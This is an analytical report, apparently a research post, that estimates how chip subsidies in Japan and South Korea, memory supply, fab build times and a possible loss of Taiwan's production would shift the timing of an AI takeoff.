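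The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports another reason to expect high output, a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI will take about 86% of TSMC's 3nm capacity by 2027. AI would get about 180,000 of the 210,000 wafers a month planned for the middle of that year, though some of those will become server processors and networking chips. That would leave few wafers to take from phone makers, so AI companies will depend more on new fabs in 2028 and 2029.

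The starting point is also uncertain, because Epoch AI says that most of its sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With an error of that size, the central estimate of about a week could become anything from five days to about two and a half weeks.

The result also depends on the unit. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power as measured here grew 2.6-fold. An extra 5% of agent capacity would equal only 12 days of growth.

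### Can Korean memory keep up with AI compute?

South Korea's DRAM target is a doubling in five years, or about 15% a year. Takeoff models assume much faster growth in AI compute. At 2.25-fold a year, it would grow 58-fold over the same five years.

More wafers are only one way to support more AI chips, however. The table adds three others under fairly favorable assumptions.

| Source of growth | Factor over five years | Growth per year |
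|---|---|---|
| Twice as many DRAM wafers | 2.0 | 15% |
| HBM's share of them rises from 20% to 60% | 3.0 | 25% |
| More data on each wafer | 1.3 | 5% |
| More computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.9 | 24% |
| All four together | about 22 | about 86% |

The last factor continues a recent trend. Rubin comes about four years after the H100 and has 8.5 times its computing power but only 3.6 times its memory. The 5% for data per wafer is a guess and could be too high for HBM, since The Decoder reports that HBM's disadvantage in wafer area per bit is growing with HBM4.

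Together, these factors would let Korean memory support AI compute growth of about 1.9-fold a year, not far below the 2.25-fold that Dean assumed. But the largest factor, the tripling of HBM's share of wafers to 60%, can happen only once, and the other three support growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Phone and PC makers would also have to accept much less memory than if HBM's share stayed the same. Ordinary DRAM's share of wafers would fall from 80% to 40% while capacity doubled, leaving it with the same number of wafers as today.

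The Korean government doesn't expect its target to satisfy demand. 赵颖 (2026) reports in *韩国史上最大规模产业投资计划* that the industry ministry forecasts the world memory market will grow fourfold in five years, or 32% a year. If that refers to the amount of memory and not its price, twice as many wafers would cover only a third of the increase in demand. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, said at the same event that the shortage would continue even if SK hynix sped up its fabs.

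The Korean program is unlikely to remove memory as a limit on takeoff. It mainly keeps the limit rising at nearly the rate assumed in the models. Without any new Korean wafers, the other three factors would support growth of about 1.6-fold a year, but the companies would surely produce many of those wafers without public support.

### Takeoff before 2029

In the *AI 2027* scenario that Dean's forecast supports, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The second Kumamoto fab will open a year later, and Rapidus is unlikely to make AI accelerators before the second half of 2029, so neither project could supply AI chips for such a takeoff.

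Korean tax credits could move the compute limit by a few days, because they apply to memory lines that are opening now. If Korean DRAM capacity grows 20% by the end of 2028 and 8% of that growth depends on state support, capacity will be about 1.3% higher than without the support. Korean companies make about five-sixths of all HBM, so the gain would be roughly five days if memory alone limited the supply of AI chips.

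Leading AI companies can get far more compute by taking it from others, and Epoch AI points out that this lets them grow faster than the world total. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while world capacity is growing 2.6-fold, though spending and capacity are not quite the same thing.

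If one company's share of the world's compute rose from 15% to 20%, it would have a third more chips. By the time-shift formula, that is equivalent to a shift of about 130 days. One large contract with a cloud company could therefore matter more to an early takeoff than all the chip subsidies in East Asia.

### Takeoff in the early 2030s

The current programs can contribute the most in this case. Kumamoto's first phase, Micron's Hiroshima expansion and several Korean memory fabs should all be producing, and Rapidus may be too. The figure of one to two weeks calculated above applies here.

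Whether a new subsidy could still help depends on how long a fab takes to build. If AI developers need the finished chips by January 2032, volume production would have to begin by mid-2031, because wafer processing, packaging and testing take more than five months. If the fab takes as long as TSMC's first one in Arizona, four and a half years, the company would have to commit to it by early 2027.

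Rapidus has been no faster. According to James, it broke ground in September 2023 and started its pilot line 19 months later, but it will begin commercial production no earlier than October 2027. The project will probably take about six years from groundbreaking to volume production of AI accelerators.

An established company can move much faster at an established site. TSMC announced an extra 3nm fab in Tainan in October 2026 and plans to start production about a year and a half later. It has suppliers, power connections and trained engineers there, and it may have done much of the preparation before the announcement. At that speed, a company could wait until about the end of 2029 to announce a fab and still deliver chips by January 2032.

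For a takeoff in these years, a billion dollars spent on machines for an existing building is worth more than the same sum spent on a new site. But the three governments' largest projects are mostly new sites. Japan is helping to fill one in Hokkaido and another in Kumamoto, and South Korea wants four fabs on a former airport.

### A later takeoff

If AI has not become transformative by the mid-2030s, investment in chips will probably have slowed, because investors are unlikely to keep funding more than a doubling of AI compute every year without very large returns. When compute grows more slowly, extra chip capacity saves more time in reaching a given level of compute. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, a 5% rise in output saves 44 days instead of 22.

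Subsidized fabs would also keep their share of world output for longer. If better chips still multiply compute by 1.35 a year, 1.5-fold annual growth in compute requires only about 11% more chips each year. A fab that its owner keeps up to date would then lose its share slowly, whereas at today's growth rates it would lose a large part of that share every year.

Subsidies would also have time to change the growth rate. If they made world output grow 1% faster every year for eight years, output would end up 8% higher, equivalent to about 72 days of growth at 1.5-fold a year. Rapidus could contribute if it survived its early difficulties and built more fabs with its own profits.

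The uncertainty is also much greater, because a decade is long enough for a glut, for companies to cut their own investment in response to subsidized rivals, or for a new kind of chip to make today's fabs less useful. A gain of two months also matters less to people who have ten years to prepare for takeoff.

### If software does most of the work

All of these gains measure when the world reaches a given amount of physical compute. AI capability depends on effective compute, which also includes better algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor a every year whatever happens to the chip supply, the formula becomes

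time gained = ln(1 + x) / [ln(G) + ln(a)] years

Faster software makes extra chips less valuable, just as faster chip growth does. The table uses a 2% rise in compute, which is close to the combined central estimates, and chip growth of 2.25-fold a year.

| Software progress | Time gained from 2% more compute |
|---|---|
| None | 9 days |
| Threefold a year | 4 days |
| Tenfold a year | 2 days |
| Doubling every month | less than a day |

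The two middle rows cover current estimates of algorithmic progress. The last row illustrates an explosion driven by software alone, which would be over before the number of chips changed much. In that case, a chip subsidy would barely affect the speed of takeoff, though it would still affect how many copies of the resulting AI the world can run.

Research may instead need many large experiments, in which case software progress depends on compute. At the extreme, 2% more research compute makes algorithms improve 2% faster. If a takeoff would otherwise take three years, with algorithms improving threefold a year, the faster research saves about 12 days and the direct effect of the additional chips saves another four. Under these assumptions, a 2% rise could save at most 16 days, and only if it lasts all three years.

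The disagreement over software therefore changes the answer by a factor of about twenty, from less than one day to 16 days. Forecasts of takeoff length differ by years, so even 16 days is small by comparison.

### Learning, competition and faster permits

These estimates count only the chips that subsidized fabs make. The fabs also lower costs elsewhere, put pressure on TSMC and come with government help that never appears in a budget. These effects differ a lot in size.

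Learning adds little in the near term. A foundry's unit costs fall by about 22% each time total past output doubles, according to the estimate discussed earlier. A 2% rise in total past output would then lower the cost of logic wafers by 0.7%. Logic is only about 13% of component spending on AI chips, so the chips would become about 0.1% cheaper, and buyers with fixed budgets could afford 0.1% more of them. That would move the compute limit by less than half a day. If memory and packaging became cheaper at the same rate, the gain would be about three days.

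Competition from Rapidus could matter more than the chips it makes. If the threat persuaded TSMC to build 2% more capacity than planned, that would gain nine days, twice the central estimate for Rapidus's own chips. 张 quotes Wei telling analysts in October that TSMC was expanding 3nm capacity in every way it could because it had no intention of leaving business to others.

It is hard to credit Rapidus with this, since it has no volume customers and TSMC's newest lines are full. Intel and Samsung are more immediate rivals. 정승필 reports that TSMC intends to raise its 3nm capacity from 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 210,000 by the middle of 2027. That increase would be five times the approved capacity of the second Kumamoto fab.

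The objection about permits and electricity is much stronger. *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years* (Wang, 2026) reports a government plan to open new fabs at least two years ahead of schedule by speeding up approvals and infrastructure. Suppose the plan allowed a single memory fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month to open in 2029 instead of 2031. If 40% of its wafers went to HBM and it displaced about three-eighths of that capacity elsewhere, world AI chip output in 2029 would be about 4.5% higher. The gain would be 20 days, about twice the central estimate for all of Korea's financial support.

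That advantage would last only until 2031, when the fab would have opened anyway, so it helps only if takeoff depends on chips made in between. The plan is also far from certain to work. SK hynix has moved up the opening of its first Yongin cleanroom by three months, not two years, and a fab that opens early needs EUV machines when ASML has few to spare. But providing permits and grid connections costs a government little compared with a 20% tax credit, and it reduces delays that chipmakers can't shorten with their own money.

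Asian governments have much less influence over the electricity that the finished chips will use. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A faster grid connection in Yongin or Tainan can help a company make more chips, but most of those chips can't be used until American power plants and transmission lines can supply them with electricity.

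## Do fabs in more countries protect AI chip supply from a disruption?

The new fabs in Japan and South Korea would protect very little AI chip output if Taiwan's exports stopped, because most AI chips need packaging that only Taiwan provides in volume. By the rough estimates below, 1% to 6% of world AI chip output could continue in 2027 and 8% to 15% in 2030, mostly because of plants in the United States. All three governments justify chip spending partly as insurance against disruption. Japan's grants may be worth their cost to buyers of ordinary chips, but they do little for AI developers until someone builds more packaging plants outside Taiwan.

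### The events at issue

In February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) published the most detailed recent estimate of the effects of a blockade or war over Taiwan. Losing Taiwan's production would cut world supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62% and of other chips by 31%, based on 2024 capacity. If industries shrink in line with their chip supply, as the model assumes, a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world GDP, and a war between the United States and China would cost 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion. Bloomberg Economics chose a year for simplicity and expects that a real blockade would end much sooner. The Institute for Economics and Peace, in figures published by Vision of Humanity, puts the first-year cost of a blockade at only 2.8%.

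The loss of AI chips would be much larger than 62%. Tom's Hardware reports that all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, so even Nvidia's Blackwell dies made in Arizona are shipped there for packaging.

Earthquakes are far more common but have done much less damage. The 1999 earthquake in central Taiwan stopped the Hsinchu fabs for roughly a week or two, mainly by cutting their power. TSMC put its losses from the January 2025 earthquake at NT$5.3 billion, about 0.14% of that year's revenue. A worse earthquake could break more machines, but fabs in Japan are also at risk. An earthquake in April 2016 halted chip plants in Kumamoto. A large earthquake near Japan's photoresist or film plants could stop fabs in all three countries.

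The Iran war tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026. Simorre's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) found that Qatar had supplied a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas in 2025, enough for about 16% of its electricity. Qatar had also supplied 86% of Taiwan's imported helium, which fabs use for cooling and leak detection. Taiwan's state gas company bought replacement cargoes at a high price. TSMC, which can recycle as much as 80–90% of its helium, reported no significant impact. By May there had been no power shortages, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

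Taiwan's use of replacement gas cargoes in 2026 is good evidence about how it would handle a distant supply shock but poor evidence about a blockade, which would stop those cargoes too. Taiwan stores only 11 days of gas, rising to 14 days from 2027. Its coal reserve lasts about 40 days, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, but coal plants could replace only part of the gas power. Some of the gas that reached Taiwan in 2026 had been bound for Japan and South Korea, so fabs there face the same shortage at the same time.

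### South Korea as a single point of failure

A conflict in Korea could reduce AI chip output almost as much as a blockade of Taiwan. Samsung and SK hynix hold about five-sixths of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Micron could not replace them for years. Unless designers put less memory on each chip, world output of AI chips would fall by about 80% once memory stocks ran out.

The usual statistics understate this risk because they measure concentration by company, not by country. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. The index is 8,100 for advanced packaging and only 4,174 for HBM, because HBM has three makers. But two of the three are South Korean, so the index for HBM rises to about 7,200 when the shares given earlier are counted by country.

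South Korea's plan to double DRAM capacity at home therefore increases output without spreading the risk. The new southwestern site is farther from the North Korean border than the fabs around Seoul, but a war could still close the ports or cut the power. Micron's expansion in Hiroshima is better protection, but even if it made only HBM, it could support about 3% of projected world computing output in 2030.

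### How much could continue without Taiwan?

**Logic** would be scarce, but it would not be the first limit on AI chip supply. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4nm chips and could keep supplying Blackwell dies. The second should add 3nm wafers from late 2027 and the third 2nm wafers by the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each fab can process about 25,000 wafers per month when fully equipped, and the third is only partly equipped in 2030, the three could process around 60,000 per month that year. Kumamoto would add 6,000.

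Samsung and Intel have more capacity, but Nvidia would have to redesign its TSMC-made chips for a different process and test them, which takes at least a year. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts the likely maximum output of Intel's main fab for 18A, its most advanced node, at 40,000 wafers per month, and Intel needs many of those for its own processors.

**Packaging** would limit output in both years. TSMC plans to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, and the American company Amkor plans to start production there by early 2028 (Nellis, Cherney and Lee, 2026, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*). In 2027, only smaller lines at Amkor, Samsung and Intel would be available. The packaging figures in the table are guesses, because these companies don't publish comparable capacities.

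**HBM** would mostly keep coming from South Korea, but SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC and could finish new HBM4 stacks only until its stock of those dies ran out. Samsung makes its own base dies.

**Materials** would be the smallest problem. Japan supplies most of the critical ones, and Japanese companies such as Ibiden could make some of the substrates that now come from Taiwan.

| Without Taiwan | 2027 | 2030 |
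|---|---|---|
| TSMC logic wafers per month | about 25,000, at 4nm | about 66,000, at 4nm to 2nm |
| Packaging wafers per month (guess) | 5,000–10,000 | 30,000–60,000 |
| Logic wafers that packaging could handle | 3,300–6,700 | 20,000–40,000 |
| Share of world AI chip output | 1–6% | 8–15% |

Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100-equivalents gives 1.7 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents a year for 2027. World output that year would otherwise be between 54 million, if the trend continues, and 150 million, which TSMC's packaging could support. Making the 615 million H100-equivalents projected for 2030 would require about 263,000 logic wafers per month.

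Kumamoto's wafers would not add any finished AI accelerators in either year, because Arizona alone could fill the available packaging lines. Kumamoto would also lose support from TSMC's headquarters. SemiAnalysis found that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, and a new fab often needs their help when yields drop. Rapidus would depend much less on Taiwan, but it has only a pilot line for packaging.

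### How likely is a disruption?

Estimates for an attack on Taiwan differ by a factor of ten:

- Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) gave a 1% chance in November 2025 that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months, or about 2% a year.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says many analysts see a "double-digit probability" of invasion within a decade. Ten percent would be about 1% a year and 30% about 3.5%.
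- The prediction market Polymarket priced an invasion by the end of 2026 at 9% in April, according to the anonymous tracking site Project Muninn (2026). That works out to about 12% a year, though such markets often overprice unlikely events.

American intelligence agencies are nearer the low end of estimates of the risk that China invades Taiwan in the next year or so. In 2026 they assessed that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027, according to The Daily Signal's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (2026).

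Experts also disagree about the form an attack would take. Bloomberg Economics rated the likelihood of war "low" and of a blockade "very low", according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. American and Taiwanese experts surveyed by Lin, Hart and colleagues thought a quarantine or blockade was more likely than an invasion within five years. A quarantine might let many ships through, which may explain part of the difference.

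### What the insurance costs

An estimate of how much the grants protect supply has to count relocated fabs differently from the earlier estimates of added capacity. A fab built in Kumamoto instead of Tainan adds nothing to world output in a normal year, but it could keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, while one built there instead of in Arizona adds no protection. In the earlier example, 75% of Kumamoto's capacity depends on grants, and TSMC would have built 80% of that elsewhere. If half of the relocated capacity would have been in Taiwan, the grants protect 45% of the fab's output (15% that is new and 30% that would have been in Taiwan), or 4.7 million H100-equivalents a year. The same method gives about 7.5 million for Rapidus in its central case.

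Kumamoto's first phase might cost Japan about $2 billion, which is that phase's share, by capacity, of a subsidy for the whole building. Rapidus has commitments of about $16 billion. The table spreads these sums over ten years. It is based on disruptions that each last one year and reduce supply by 550 million H100-equivalents, and on the generous assumption that both fabs could get their chips packaged.

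| Yearly chance of losing Taiwan | Expected loss per year (H100-equivalents) | Kumamoto preserves per year | Rapidus preserves per year | Cost per unit, Kumamoto | Cost per unit, Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 million | 47,000 | 75,000 | $4,300 | $21,000 |
| 3% | 16.5 million | 140,000 | 225,000 | $1,400 | $7,000 |
| 10% | 55 million | 470,000 | 750,000 | $430 | $2,100 |

These costs are somewhat overstated because they count the whole subsidy as insurance against a disruption, although the fabs also make chips in normal years. Without packaging, however, the subsidy would preserve no AI chips. The same money would protect more AI chips if it paid for a packaging plant in Japan.

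A stockpile could also be cheaper. The logic dies for Rubins equivalent to 4.7 million H100s cost about $660 million. Nvidia could store that many dies outside Taiwan and keep replacing old ones with new ones, though customers would have to give up those chips once, during a shortage, and the dies would still need packaging. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are hard to stockpile or substitute. This is true of the thousands of different chips in cars and machines, but Nvidia sells millions of a single accelerator.

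The grants look better as insurance for the whole economy. Kumamoto's protected output is 2,700 wafers per month, perhaps 0.5% of Taiwan's advanced capacity in 2030. If that output prevented 0.5% of the damage in Bloomberg Economics' year-long blockade, it would save about $30 billion. Even a 1% yearly risk of such a blockade would justify a $2 billion grant within ten years. If the blockade lasted three months and did a quarter of the damage, the yearly risk would have to be nearly 3%. Phone and car chips can use simpler packaging, which many countries offer, so Kumamoto's wafers would be more useful for phones and cars than for AI.

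### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because they believe China hesitates to attack while it also needs the chips, and that the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. Hsu (2022) warned that TSMC could build so much abroad that Taiwan would lose this protection. Taiwan's informal rule that foreign fabs stay two generations behind serves to preserve it.

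By contrast, Ketagalan Media (2026) argues that the United States has more reason to prevent a disruption when Taiwanese production is part of its own industry. TSMC's foreign fabs still need Taiwanese engineers and packaging, so for now they create new ties without ending the dependence on Taiwan. Ketagalan Media's argument will weaken as Arizona gets its own packaging and research staff.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips could also make Taiwan a target. Stratechery argues that if AI were about to give the United States an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. Dependence would then no longer deter an attack at the time when AI chips mattered most.

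The projects in Japan and South Korea are probably too small to change the risk of an attack much, but they also offer little protection. Kumamoto and Rapidus together would preserve about 2.2% of the AI chip output that would otherwise be lost. If building them raised the yearly risk of an attack from 3% to 3.07%, that would cancel their value as insurance, while an equal fall in the risk would double it. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of war, so the dispute over the silicon shield matters more for TSMC's much larger plans in Arizona.

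### What a sudden loss would do to takeoff

Existing chips would keep running during a disruption, and most of them are in the United States. If the world's stock of AI chips normally grows 2.25-fold a year, a year of production at 10% of the planned level would cut that year's growth from 125% to 12.5%. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the world would reach every later level of compute about ten months late. War damage could make the delay far longer, since a fab takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

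If a disruption that delays compute growth by ten months has a 3% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one from 2027 to 2030 is about 11%. The expected delay is about nine days for each year of exposure, but that average is misleading because the likely outcomes are no delay or a very long one. A takeoff forecast should therefore keep nearly the same median date but put noticeably more probability on much later dates.

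If packaging is available, Kumamoto and Rapidus could shorten the ten-month delay by about ten days. At a 3% annual risk of disruption, the expected gain is about a third of a day per year, far less than the one to two weeks the subsidies may gain in normal times.

AI developers could partly offset the loss of Taiwan's chips by moving chips from serving customers to research. A company that used a third of its compute for research could double that share and still serve half its customers' demand. If better software can drive takeoff on existing chips, the loss might therefore delay takeoff by much less than ten months. If progress needs ever larger training runs, the delay could be longer, especially if a financial crash also cut investment in AI.

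*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI development much more than China's, because the West depends on Taiwan for new chips. China's own chips are fewer and less advanced, but its fabs could keep making them while Western supply nearly stopped. The longer the disruption lasted, the more of its lead in compute the West could lose.
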